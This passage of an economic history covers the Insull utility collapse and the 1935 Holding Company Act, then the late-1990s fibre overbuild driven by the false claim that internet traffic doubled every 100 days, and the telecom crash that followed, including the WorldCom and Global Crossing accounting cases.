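| 1930 | 74.9 | 10.7 | 40.1 | 2.66¢ | $1,991m |
| 1931 | 71.9 | 11.4 | 36.9 | 2.75¢ | $1,976m |
| 1932 | 63.7 | 11.5 | 31.0 | 2.85¢ | $1,814m |
| 1933 | 65.9 | 11.4 | 33.9 | 2.66¢ | $1,755m |
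| 1935 | 77.6 | 13.5 | 40.9 | 2.46¢ | $1,912m |
| 1937 | 99.4 | 16.9 | 53.5 | 2.19¢ | $2,181m |
| 1940 | 117.9 | 23.3 | 59.6 | 2.07¢ | $2,435m |

Electricity use fell by 15% between 1929 and 1932 and passed its old peak in 1935. Factories and other large customers cut their use by 28%, but households increased theirs by 21%. Households paid about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour and large customers about 1.5 cents, so the growth in household use made up for much of the lost revenue. In 1931, when Insull was running out of shares to pledge, national revenue from electricity sales was still slightly higher than in 1929. It then fell to 6% below the 1929 level in 1932 and 9% below in 1933.

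More homes also gained electricity. Gould puts the number of household customers at about 8 million in 1920, and his figures for 1942 imply about 26 million. By 1940, 78.7% of occupied homes had electric lights, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

The demand forecasts were right about long-run growth but wrong about its timing. In the late 1920s Insull told *Forbes* that a disastrous slump for electric utilities was "practically inconceivable". Compared with other industries, he was nearly right. But sales had grown by about 10% a year between 1926 and 1929, and at that rate they would have reached 101 billion kilowatt-hours in 1932. Actual sales that year were 37% lower, and they did not reach 101 billion until 1939. Even household sales were 15% below their earlier trend in 1932. A seven-year delay was too long for a company that needed uninterrupted growth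 to pay its debts.

The industry had some spare capacity in the meantime. Generating capacity had roughly doubled between 1922 and 1930, about in line with sales, so the utilities had not built far ahead of demand before the Depression. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Fixed Investment in Structures* implies that construction of electric power structures then fell by 82% between 1930 and 1933, after inflation. The overbuild was much milder than the railways', if there was one at all. DBnomics' *Utilities* shows the profits of electric and gas companies falling from $483m in 1929 to $241m in 1933, but the industry as a whole never made a loss. Profits passed their 1929 level in 1937.

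### Who lost the money

The best estimate of the losses comes from *Losses to the Public in The Insull Collapse* (Taylor, 1962), which follows the group's securities until 1946, when the reorganisations were complete. The public owned $2,647m of them in 1932 and lost $638m, or 24.1%. Almost all the loss was in the holding companies and the investment companies above them. An early estimate, quoted by American Heritage, was nearly $800m.

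Investors who owned only holding-company shares did much worse than Taylor's average loss of 24%. A lawyer who watched investors file claims at the receiver's office recalled clerks, schoolteachers and farmers who "had lost every penny". Taylor's average includes the securities of operating companies, which lost very little, and fourteen years of recovery, which did not help anyone who had to sell in 1932.

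Investors in the operating companies mostly avoided losses because the power stations still earned money and these investors had the first claim on it. Holding-company bondholders had a claim only on shares in other companies, and those shares paid nothing until the companies below had met their own debts.

Some utilities did not survive intact. Time contrasted Insull's three "Grade A" Chicago companies with the mix of small and large utilities under Middle West. Middle West lost many subsidiaries through foreclosure and receivership before it reorganised as the Middle West Corporation.

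### Was the Depression to blame?

The value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange fell from $90bn to $16bn in about three years, so Insull's investors would have had heavy paper losses even if he had borrowed much less. Without the Depression, he could probably have sold new securities to repay the old ones, and his group might have survived. In testimony quoted in Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron*, Insull called his dependence on Chicago banks "one of my great mistakes" and said that closer relations with banks in other cities might have saved him in 1932.

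The Depression set off the collapse, but it does not explain why the losses fell where they did. Comparing investors within the same pyramid is more informative than comparing the Chicago utilities with Middle West, because Chicago was a richer market than the small towns Middle West served. Investors in the same pyramid depended on the same power stations and customers and went through the same slump, but those at the bottom lost little while many at the top lost nearly everything. Most operating companies could survive the fall in earnings, but the layers of debt above them meant that the holding companies could not.

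### The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935

Congress responded in 1935 with the Public Utility Holding Company Act, a law aimed at the pyramids. Its most disputed clause, which opponents called the "death sentence", told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the new federal regulator of financial markets, to limit each holding company to a single integrated utility system. Groups with scattered utilities had to sell those that did not fit into one system. According to *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)* (Brent, 2023), the Act also generally prohibited holding companies more than two levels above their subsidiaries. Remaining holding companies had to satisfy the SEC when they issued securities, bought utilities or did business with their own subsidiaries.

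Three groups, including Insull's, had controlled about half of the country's electricity generation. The SEC broke them up, and about 45 regional, state and local companies took their place. More than 40% of the firms studied in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) became independent. Cudahy and Henderson credit the law with strengthening the utilities' finances.

It is less clear whether the pyramids had harmed the utilities they owned. Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, examined share prices as the bill moved through Congress. When the bill looked more likely to pass, both the top holding companies and their subsidiaries lost value. He takes this as evidence that a subsidiary's outside shareholders had benefited from having a controlling owner. If holding companies had mainly drained money from their utilities through fees, the subsidiaries' shares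 should have risen. The result is consistent with the argument that holding companies gave their utilities shared engineering and cheaper capital, but it does not show that the companies at the top could safely carry so much debt.

Congress created exemptions from the Act in 1978 and 1992 and repealed it in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*.

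## Internet traffic forecasts and the fibre built on them, 1996 to 2001

The telecom companies that laid optical fibre in the late 1990s built far ahead of demand, whereas America's electric utilities in the 1920s had added generating capacity about as fast as their sales grew. Many of the telecom companies relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. That was still faster growth than in any other communications service. The optimists were right that internet use would grow enormously, but they built for much faster growth than occurred.

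### Where the 100-day claim came from

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. UUNet ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that join local networks together. Its chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, gave the estimate in a white paper that the software company Inktomi published in 1997. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, calls this the first formal mention of the figure.

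The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published in April 1998, states twice that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The chapter on building the internet attributes the figure to UUNet, but the introduction presents it as fact and gives the source only in an endnote. The Associated Press then reported the company's estimate as something "the government said", although Dreazen found that WorldCom was the department's only source.

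By 2000, people with good reason to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months were instead repeating it. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecom regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and took this as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, cites both men and notes that nobody had produced hard data for the claim.

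### Capacity and traffic

UUNet's executives were mostly describing the capacity of their own network. Capacity is the most that a network's links can carry, while traffic is what customers send. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell gave UUNet's American capacity in OC12-miles, each of which is one mile of a link that carries 622 million bits a second. Odlyzko reports in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that O'Dell's slides showed 5,281 OC12-miles in mid-1997, 38,485 in mid-1998 and 268,794 in mid-1999. Capacity therefore grew about sevenfold a year, or doubled about every 130 days, although O'Dell told the audience it grew tenfold a year.

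In *off-topic*, a discussion on a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) recounts an email from the end of 2000 in which O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. So by then O'Dell, the source of the 100-day claim, was giving roughly the right figure for traffic.

Capacity can outgrow traffic for a while, because companies extend their networks to new cities and upgrade links in large steps. But if capacity grows eightfold a year and traffic only doubles, the average link is a quarter as full after one year and a sixteenth as full after two. John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, said in an interview in early 1998 that its internet revenue was doubling each year and that UUNet's bandwidth was growing tenfold. If both were true, revenue per unit of capacity was falling by 80% a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) noted in *The size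 and growth rate of the Internet* that this was odd, since UUNet had not cut its prices by nearly that much.

The capacity growth may not have lasted either. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* records that in March 2001 UUNet's website advertised enough OC12-miles to circle the earth ten times. This is about 250,000 miles, slightly less than O'Dell's figure for mid-1999, so either the website was badly out of date or the network had stopped growing.

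Even experts confused capacity with traffic. At a conference in May 1998, Bob Lucky, an industry insider, asked Sidgmore about traffic growth. Sidgmore answered with capacity figures, and Odlyzko concludes from the transcript that neither man noticed. Sidgmore had also told the audience that other carriers were not growing as fast as UUNet, which was taking market share from them.

Listeners' confusion does not explain everything UUNet's executives said. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. WorldCom later maintained that the figure referred to its network's capacity, and Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer and by then a WorldCom executive, called it an honest description of the demand the company was seeing. Some engineers remember O'Dell giving a doubling time of nine months, which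 would have been much closer to the truth, but Odlyzko knew of no document from the time that supports this.

### How Coffman and Odlyzko measured the traffic

Until 1995 the US National Science Foundation funded the main internet backbone and published data on its traffic. The commercial carriers that replaced it published very little. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at the telephone company AT&T, estimated American backbone traffic at the end of 1997 from several kinds of incomplete evidence.

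Coffman and Odlyzko began with home users. About 20 million accounts were online for an average of 25 hours a month and downloaded about 5,000 bits a second, or roughly 1,000 terabytes (TB) a month in total. Offices had more computers than homes, so the researchers expected total traffic of at least 2,000 TB. The five largest public exchange points, where carriers pass traffic to one another, handled about 1,200 TB a month. The researchers took this to be 30% of the total, which gave 4,000 TB. The carrier MCI reported 170 TB a week and had 20% to 30% of the market, which implied a total of 2,500 to 3,700 TB a month.

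The 30% share was partly a guess, but the estimates roughly agree. The table also gives their later estimates, which Odlyzko extended to 2001. For comparison, it shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (TB a month) | Traffic if it doubled every 100 days from 1996 (TB a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
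| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3.0 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

By the end of 2000, the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days overstated traffic at least a thousandfold. That conclusion would hold even if the traffic estimates were off by a factor of two or three.

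The claim had been about right in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public. Traffic grew roughly a hundredfold over those two years, which is tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. But Inktomi's data ended in 1996, so the growth rate was already out of date when the Commerce Department published it. Cerf, then at MCI, wrote in a November 1997 email that traffic on the company's backbone was growing 100% a year. A Columbia University page of internet statistics includes the email and MCI figures showing 90% growth in the year to that month.

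Coffman and Odlyzko, in *Growth of the Internet* (2001), found no further slowdown in internet traffic growth between 1997 and 2000. They argued that telecom shares crashed in 2000 because investors realised traffic had never grown as fast as they had thought, rather than because growth had suddenly slowed.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error, as coach-tax records could have in the 1840s. The backbone carried about 15 TB a month at the end of 1994. If that had doubled every three months for six years, it would have reached 250 million TB a month. That is about 5 million bits a second, day and night, for each of 150 million American users. Most users then connected through modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, typically for less than an hour a day.

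By "doubling", Coffman and Odlyzko meant growth of anything from 70% to 150% a year. Other researchers estimated faster growth. The consultancy RHK estimated that traffic was tripling each year. Larry Roberts, one of the designers of the internet's predecessor, put growth in early 2001 at four times a year, a figure that Odlyzko disputed, according to Caslon. All of these estimates are far below the 100-day claim.

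### How much capacity each forecast required

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.5, each year and nearly 2,000 over three years. Over the same three years, it would grow only 64-fold at Roberts's rate and 8-fold with annual doubling. A company that expected the 100-day rate would therefore plan for about 250 times as much traffic after three years as one that expected annual doubling.

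The internet was also a small part of what long-distance networks carried. Odlyzko argues in *What caused the telecom crash* that planners overestimated the internet's growth rate and applied it to the whole network. The table starts from his figures for American long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997 and applies each growth rate for four years.

| Use | Share at end of 1997 | Annual growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) | Size if the internet doubled every 100 days |
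|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 | 66 |
| Private lines and other business data networks | 45% | 40% | 173 | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 | 248,000 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 | about 249,000 |

If Internet traffic doubles every year, total demand grows about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of the actual growth. Total demand grows about 2,500-fold if traffic doubles every 100 days, even without the second mistake. Almost no amount of fibre would have looked excessive to someone who believed that forecast.

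Many people in the industry also believed that any new capacity would fill up almost at once. In April 1998 Jack Grubman, an influential telecom analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". A month later, Britain's academic network, JANET, seemed to prove him right when it doubled its link to the United States from 45 to 90 million bits a second and announced within days that afternoon use was exceeding 80 million.

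But in JANET's own records, Coffman and Odlyzko found that daily traffic from America had risen by less than a third, so the link was emptier on average than before. On the Swiss academic network's transatlantic link, traffic grew by 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001 while capacity grew by 165%. The new capacity from large upgrades did eventually fill, but traffic kept growing at roughly the same rate as before.

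### Why companies built so much

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US local telephone service to competition. It overrode state and local rules that kept new companies out, and it required established local companies to connect with their rivals and lease them parts of their networks. The Act probably contributed to the long-distance fibre boom by encouraging investors to back new telecom companies of all kinds, and by creating local companies that needed long-distance capacity. It does not explain the boom alone, because long-distance service was already competitive.

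Dreazen reports that more than a dozen companies built expensive networks because they believed traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Irrational Exuberance*, written by consultants in strategy+business, found that telecom companies often forecast a market's total demand without allowing for competitors. In the American local market, the new companies' projected shares added up to 20 times the actual demand. Railway promoters had made the same mistake in the 1840s, when several lines counted the same coach passengers.

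Each company also had good reason to lay more fibre than it needed immediately. Suppose it costs $50,000 a mile to get permission, dig a trench and bury a cable, and each strand of fibre in the cable adds $100. A cable with 24 strands costs $52,400 a mile, and one with 96 strands costs $59,600. The company gets four times as much fibre for 14% more money and avoids digging again. Odlyzko (2023) writes in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that carriers commonly buried four conduits, the pipes that hold the cable, and put fibre in only one. But when a dozen companies do this, and several dig along the same route, the country ends up with a great deal of spare fibre.

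Fibre statistics distinguish route miles from fibre miles. A mile of trench with a 96-strand cable is one route mile and 96 fibre miles. American long-distance fibre miles grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to Odlyzko's figures. Route miles would have grown less if companies were putting more strands in each new trench than in earlier ones.

Meanwhile, each strand could carry much more data. Fibre carries data as pulses of laser light, and wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends many colours of light down one strand, each with its own stream of data. Equipment at one end combines the colours and equipment at the other separates them, so a company can multiply the capacity of a buried cable by replacing that equipment, without digging.

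The industry at first underestimated the need for WDM. Around 1990, carriers and most of their suppliers expected data to grow about as slowly as voice calls and argued that WDM would be unnecessary. Around 1995, most of the industry thought eight colours would be enough for the foreseeable future. By 2002, a system with 80 colours could send 800 billion bits a second down a single strand, while all American backbone traffic averaged about 300 billion. The internet could not have run on one strand, since traffic goes to many places and has busy hours, but the comparison shows how little fibre it needed.

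Odlyzko estimates that advances in WDM multiplied the capacity of a strand by 100 over the four years. With five times as much fibre, potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew fourfold. The 500-fold figure overstates the capacity companies paid for, because it assumes the best available WDM on every strand, and they never bought most of that equipment.

Without WDM, the glut might have been small. Fibre increased fivefold, only slightly more than the fourfold increase in demand, and engineers remember a shortage of capacity in 1997. Even a planner who forecast traffic correctly could have laid far too much fibre by underestimating WDM. WDM also let owners of older cables add capacity without paying for a new trench.

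*Words Matter* (2003), a TaoSecurity blog post that draws on The Economist, cites Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150bn on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50bn elsewhere. The estimate is rough because it depends on which networks count as unnecessary. By comparison, Odlyzko calculates that carrying all American long-distance (backbone) internet traffic cost only about $2bn a year at 2002 prices. Prices had already fallen steeply by then, so builders in 1998 could reasonably have hoped for a larger market.

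Even before the crash, traffic was a poor guide to revenue. In 2000, American mobile phones generated about 1,500 TB of traffic a month, compared with at least 20,000 TB on the internet backbones. Yet mobile companies took in about $49bn that year, and internet connections brought in less than $25bn. Customers paid far more per byte for mobile calls than for internet traffic.

### Global Crossing's accurate forecast

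Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002, had not relied on the 100-day claim. According to Odlyzko, who learned about its business plan when lawyers consulted him on litigation after the crash, the company assumed that demand would double each year, which was about right.

Groups of established telephone companies had built the earlier transatlantic cables. Global Crossing built the first one outside those groups, and planned to sell capacity to newer carriers that would otherwise have had to buy it from the established companies at high prices. It expected little competition because undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits would be hard for others to get, but a series of rivals got them. Odlyzko thinks the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days inspired these companies to enter the market.

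If one cable has a market to itself and demand doubles each year, its traffic grows eightfold in three years. If five more cables of the same size open during that time and the six share the market equally, the first cable's traffic grows by only a third. Its revenue falls if competition cuts the price by more than a quarter. Global Crossing could therefore have lost money even with a perfect forecast of demand, because other companies forecast it badly.

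Odlyzko also blames Global Crossing's expansion into networks on land, and says the company manipulated its accounts later, once competition had arrived. His account is one well-informed outsider's recollection, so it does not establish how much each problem contributed. He found only one observer, the technology writer George Gilder, who remarked in print that Global Crossing was assuming growth of 100% a year while the rest of the industry talked of 1,000%. Odlyzko thinks Gilder drew the wrong conclusion from this.

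### Who knew the true growth rate

In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed during the boom. He reported that many of those who had joined the industry late or worked at small companies took seriously the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Some had seen such growth themselves. One said traffic at their own business had grown a thousandfold in two years, though such growth is easier from a small base.

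Experienced engineers at large carriers mostly knew the claim was false by the late 1990s. They could see how much traffic UUNet exchanged with their own networks, salespeople told them which customers it was winning, and suppliers told them how much equipment it was buying. But they rarely disputed the claim in public. Some did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at the carrier Genuity feared that if they gave the true growth rate, people would think the company was losing market share. The claim also helped engineers get funding, since nobody looked closely at expansion plans when traffic was expected to grow very quickly.

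AT&T employed both Coffman and Odlyzko, yet its internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. When some customers asked about the discrepancy, the division called Odlyzko to a meeting at the end of 2000. The managers had never heard of his research. He persuaded them that internet traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining market share rather than losing it. This should have been good news, but many of the people in the room seemed disappointed. Odlyzko suspected that some had become attached to the idea of explosive growth, and he noted that a story about losing market share was useful for getting more resources from the company.

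Odlyzko (2010), in *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences*, calls gullibility the main cause of bubbles. Gullibility may explain why investors accepted the claim, but the engineers' replies suggest that incentives better explain why the people who knew the truth kept quiet. Investors did not need inside information to question the claim, because Coffman and Odlyzko had published their estimate in October 1998, two years before Crowe told analysts that fibre would run short.

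## The telecom crash and what became of the fibre

By 2000 the price of sending data between large cities was falling by about 70% a year. The new carriers had borrowed heavily, expecting much higher revenue, and by the end of 2002 most of the companies that had built America's long-distance networks had filed for bankruptcy. Their networks kept running and traffic kept growing, but much of the fibre they had buried stayed unused for more than a decade.

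### Who paid for the networks

The builders sold shares, took out bank loans, borrowed from their equipment makers and issued high-yield bonds, which pay more interest than ordinary bonds because the borrower is more likely to default. Noam, in *The Fundamental Volatility of the Digital Economy*, puts borrowing by American telecom companies between 1999 and 2001 at more than $320bn. Many new carriers spent more cash than they took in, so they had to keep raising money to finish building and to pay interest on earlier debt.

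Spending also made it easier for carriers to raise more money. According to strategy+business, analysts valued new local carriers mainly by how many markets they had entered and how much they had spent on plant and equipment. Lenders then offered more credit to companies with higher share prices. For a while, a carrier could increase its valuation by building in another city, whether or not it had customers there.

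Equipment makers often sold to carriers through vendor financing, in which the seller lends the buyer the purchase price. Suppose equipment that costs $60m to make sells for $100m on credit. The maker reports $100m of revenue and $40m of profit, but so far it has spent $60m and received no cash. If the customer fails and the maker recovers $14m, it has lost $46m on a sale it reported as profitable.

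Equipment makers that lent to carriers could recover little when the carriers failed. Nortel, a large Canadian equipment maker, extended $150m of credit to NETtel, a young carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4m, or 14% of the credit.

Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment. Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001) shows that by September 2000 the company had promised customers $8.1bn in loans and guarantees, of which they had used $2.0bn. A year later Lucent had cut the total to $5.3bn, but customers had used $3.0bn, and Lucent had set aside $2.1bn to cover expected losses on that $3.0bn. Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* implies a similar proportion at the end of 2001, with $887m set aside against about $1,350m of customer loans.

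Lucent said it reviewed each borrower carefully. But its customers often demanded financing before they would consider a bid, and a manufacturer that refused could lose the sale to a competitor. The strategy+business consultants found that sales staff, who wanted to close deals, usually prevailed over the finance staff who were supposed to check the customer's business plan.

Lucent's largest problem borrower was Winstar, which offered businesses wireless connections. Winstar owed Lucent $700m when it went bankrupt in April 2001. According to Treasury & Risk (2001), Winstar sued Lucent for $10bn, claiming that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by failing to provide all the credit it had promised in 1998. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report more revenue, and ordered Lucent to return $188m. Sellers therefore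 created some of the demand for equipment during the boom.

### How the crash spread

The annual price of a high-speed link between New York and Los Angeles fell from $1.8m in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography, cited by the Richmond Fed. These prices are approximate, since Mark (2002) reports in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* that the highest quote for a given link was often four times the lowest. TeleGeography's analyst told Mark that carriers were now setting prices based on their short-term costs and their fear of bankruptcy.

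Traffic did not grow fast enough to make up for the fall in prices. American internet traffic roughly doubled in 2001 and grew by 85% in 2002, a 3.7-fold increase over two years, but the price of the New York–Los Angeles link fell to 11% of its 2000 level. A carrier whose traffic grew with the market and was all sold at the new price would have lost 60% of its revenue. Long contracts at older prices softened the fall until they expired.

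Carriers also lost one another as customers. During the boom, many had filled gaps in their networks by buying strands of fibre from other builders, usually through an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a long-term right to use part of another carrier's cable. These sales had almost stopped by early 2001, according to Lightwave's *Dark fiber market moves into metropolitan networking* (2002). Builders had counted the sales as demand for fibre, but the buyers depended on continued funding from the same investors as the builders.

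Investors then stopped lending. Until 2000, Nortel had regularly passed the loans it made to customers on to banks and other lenders. In 2001 those lenders mostly stopped taking them, and Nortel itself had trouble borrowing. Its debt rose from 6% to 47% of its total capital that year, partly because large losses had reduced its shareholders' equity. Carriers that could no longer sell bonds could not borrow from their equipment supplier either.

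Carriers saved cash by cancelling equipment orders. Corning, a leading maker of fibre, estimated that world demand for long-distance and undersea fibre fell by about 70% in 2002, according to Converge Digest. Nortel's revenue fell from $28bn in 2000 to $17.5bn in 2001, according to CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery*, and the company lost about $27bn that year. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, reported a loss of $50.6bn, more than half of what American companies had spent on fibre in five years.

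Most of Nortel's and JDS Uniphase's losses were write-downs of companies they had bought with their own shares at boom prices, so their cash losses were much smaller. Lucent had made similar purchases. In June 2000 it bought Chromatis, which was developing optical equipment for city networks. Lucent expected the product to bring in $375m in its 2001 financial year and $1bn in 2002, but abandoned it before the 2001 financial year ended.

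Odlyzko points out that the telecom services industry as a whole did not crash. Its total revenue was still rising in 2002, because mobile companies were booming and the established local telephone companies were stable. Long-distance carriers' revenue fell, mainly because they earned less from voice calls. The new carriers, their investors and their suppliers suffered the worst losses.

### Adding up the losses

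In July 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave the Senate the best-known totals. In *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (Powell, 2002), he said that the sector had lost about $2tn of market value in two years and that nearly 500,000 Americans had lost telecom jobs. He also cited estimates that the sector owed nearly $1tn, a total that included the debt of healthy companies. Noam's figure for American investors' losses, about $3tn, is higher because it also covers internet and other technology companies.

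The $2tn loss is measured from peak share prices, so it includes gains that many shareholders had held only on paper. Builders spent much less. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, reports that companies laid nearly 40 million miles of fibre in the United States in five years for about $90bn.

Defaults are a better measure of what lenders lost. By April 2002, the telecom default rate, averaged over the previous twelve months, was far above the average for all industries, according to Noam. Communications of the ACM counts more than 60 telecom bankruptcies by 2002. Global Crossing and WorldCom alone listed more than $53bn of debt when they filed.

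Job losses at the suppliers continued for years. Lucent had 153,000 employees and $38.3bn of revenue in 1999, but only 29,800 employees and $8.8bn of revenue in 2006, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Some employees left with businesses that Lucent sold or spun off, but in the 2001 financial year alone, Lucent recorded the cost of about 39,000 departures, including 8,500 early retirements.

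### Global Crossing and the capacity swaps

Global Crossing's demand forecast was about right, but the company had not expected so many rivals. By early 2003 the transatlantic cables had 2.7 trillion bits a second of capacity in use and could have carried 12.3 trillion if fully equipped, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). Noam's chart of the same glut shows hardly any use of the cables, but its usage line appears to count only telephone calls and so to leave out the data traffic that companies had mainly built the new cables to carry.

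As prices fell, Global Crossing increasingly relied on capacity swaps. Suppose carrier A sells carrier B a 20-year right to use one of its routes for $100m, and buys a similar right from B for the same price. The two payments cancel out. But if A counts the $100m from its sale as revenue immediately, and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years in its accounts, it reports a first-year profit of $95m on the swap. B can do the same.

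Swapping capacity could make sense if each carrier needed the other's route. But by 2001, outsiders could not easily tell how much of the reported demand for fibre came from carriers trading with each other. Global Crossing's formal accounts spread revenue from capacity sales over the life of each contract, but the company emphasised to investors a measure it called "cash revenue", which included the whole payment at once. Regulators later faulted it for not disclosing how much of its cash revenue came from swaps. Qwest, another large carrier that had swapped capacity, admitted major accounting errors in July 2002.

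Swaps brought in no money to pay interest. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002 with $12.4bn of debt. Its shares had once been worth nearly $50bn, and its shareholders received nothing.

### WorldCom

WorldCom had become one of America's largest telecom companies by buying dozens of others, including the long-distance carrier MCI in 1998. It paid for many of them with its own highly valued shares. It could no longer grow this way after regulators blocked its purchase of Sprint in 2000 and its share price fell.

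One of WorldCom's largest costs was the fees it paid other telephone companies to use their lines. It had signed long leases expecting rapid growth, and still had to pay for them when that growth did not arrive. A company should deduct running costs like these from profit in the period it incurs them. From early 2001, WorldCom's managers instead recorded billions of dollars of these fees as capital expenditure, as if the company had bought a lasting asset. A company deducts the cost of such an asset over several years, so a $100m bill spread over 20 years reduces each year's profit by only $5m.

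In June 2002 WorldCom admitted misclassifying $3.8bn. It had reported a profit of $1.4bn for 2001, but without the false entries it would have reported a loss. Dreazen put the irregularities at more than $7.4bn later that year, and investigators eventually found about $11bn, including misused reserves and false revenue. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002, in what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy in history. Bernard Ebbers, its former chief executive, was later sentenced to 25 years in prison.

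WorldCom's shares had lost about 99% of their value before investors learned of the fraud. They peaked at about $64 in 1999 and were down to 83 cents at the last close before the announcement. Falling telecom prices, slower growth and heavy debt had caused the decline.

The fraud still harmed people who invested late. In May 2001 WorldCom sold nearly $12bn of bonds, then the largest such sale by an American company, to lenders who relied on its false accounts. Investors who bought shares in 2001 also paid more than they would have if they had seen the true figures. The fraud may have hurt competitors too, since they had to explain why WorldCom seemed more profitable than they were.

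Across the sector, fraud mostly hid losses and delayed their discovery. Bandwidth prices fell for honest and dishonest carriers alike, and Level 3's shares had lost more than 95% of their value by 2002 without any comparable scandal. At WorldCom, the disguised fees were partly for capacity it had leased in expectation of growth, so the overbuild preceded the fraud and created some of the costs that managers hid.

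### How much of the fibre was in use?

Articles about the crash often say that only 2.7% or 5% of the fibre was in use, but such figures depend heavily on what one counts. Suppose a cable has 100 strands, each of which can carry 80 colours of light using WDM. The owner lights 25 strands with eight colours each, and the lit colours are 10% full on average. The owner has lit 25% of the strands but only 2.5% of the potential capacity (200 colours out of 8,000), and traffic uses 0.25% of that potential.

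Several trade publications explain where the estimates came from. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) traces the estimates of the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002) gives figures from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), whose members included equipment makers, and Channel Futures (2001) gives an estimate from the consultancy TeleChoice. The lowest estimate of lit strands comes from the newsletter Cook Report, in *Trapped in a glut of surplus bandwidth with no apparent way out* (2002).

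| Estimate | Made or cited by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 45–75% | TIA, for end of 2001 | Strands lit in American city networks |
| 35% | Merrill Lynch, 2001 | Strands lit by American carriers |
| 25% | TIA, 2002 | Strands lit in American long-distance networks |
| 20% | TeleChoice, 2001 | Strands lit in the United States |
| 10% | TeleGeography, 2003 | Strands carrying traffic |
| 5–6% | Cook Report, 2002 | Long-distance strands lit, or likely to be lit in the foreseeable future |
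| 3% | Merrill Lynch, 2001 | Average traffic as a share of active capacity |
| 1.3% | TeleGeography, 2003 | Potential capacity into Chicago that was lit |

The 2.7% figure comes from Dreazen, who attributed it to TeleGeography and described it as the share of installed fibre in use. It was probably not the share of strands in use, since TeleGeography put that at about 10% a few months later. It is closer to the firm's estimates of the share of potential capacity in use, which were 1.3% for Chicago and 1.8% for Europe. Alternatively, it may have come from a study described in WHTop's *TeleGeography Releases Metro Fiber Data* (2002), in which business internet connections accounted for less than 3% of lit long-distance capacity.

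The 5% figure was circulating by June 2001, when Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported, without naming a source, that 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. Hardy thought people accepted such guesses because they were close to Merrill Lynch's 3%, even though that figure measured traffic. The 5% figure seems too low for the whole country, but it may have been right for some routes. The estimates suggest that carriers had lit between a tenth and a third of their long-distance strands in 2002.

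Low use does not prove that a network is overbuilt. Hardy quotes an analyst who said carriers expected new cables to last them 10 or 15 years, so they would use little of the fibre at first. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reports Qwest's argument that dark fibre was not a glut, because lighting it would cost a competitor one to two times as much as laying it. This is a good reason not to count dark strands as supply. But the price of lit capacity was falling by two thirds a year even with most strands dark, so carriers had already lit more than they could sell at a price that would pay their debts.

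### How long traffic took to catch up

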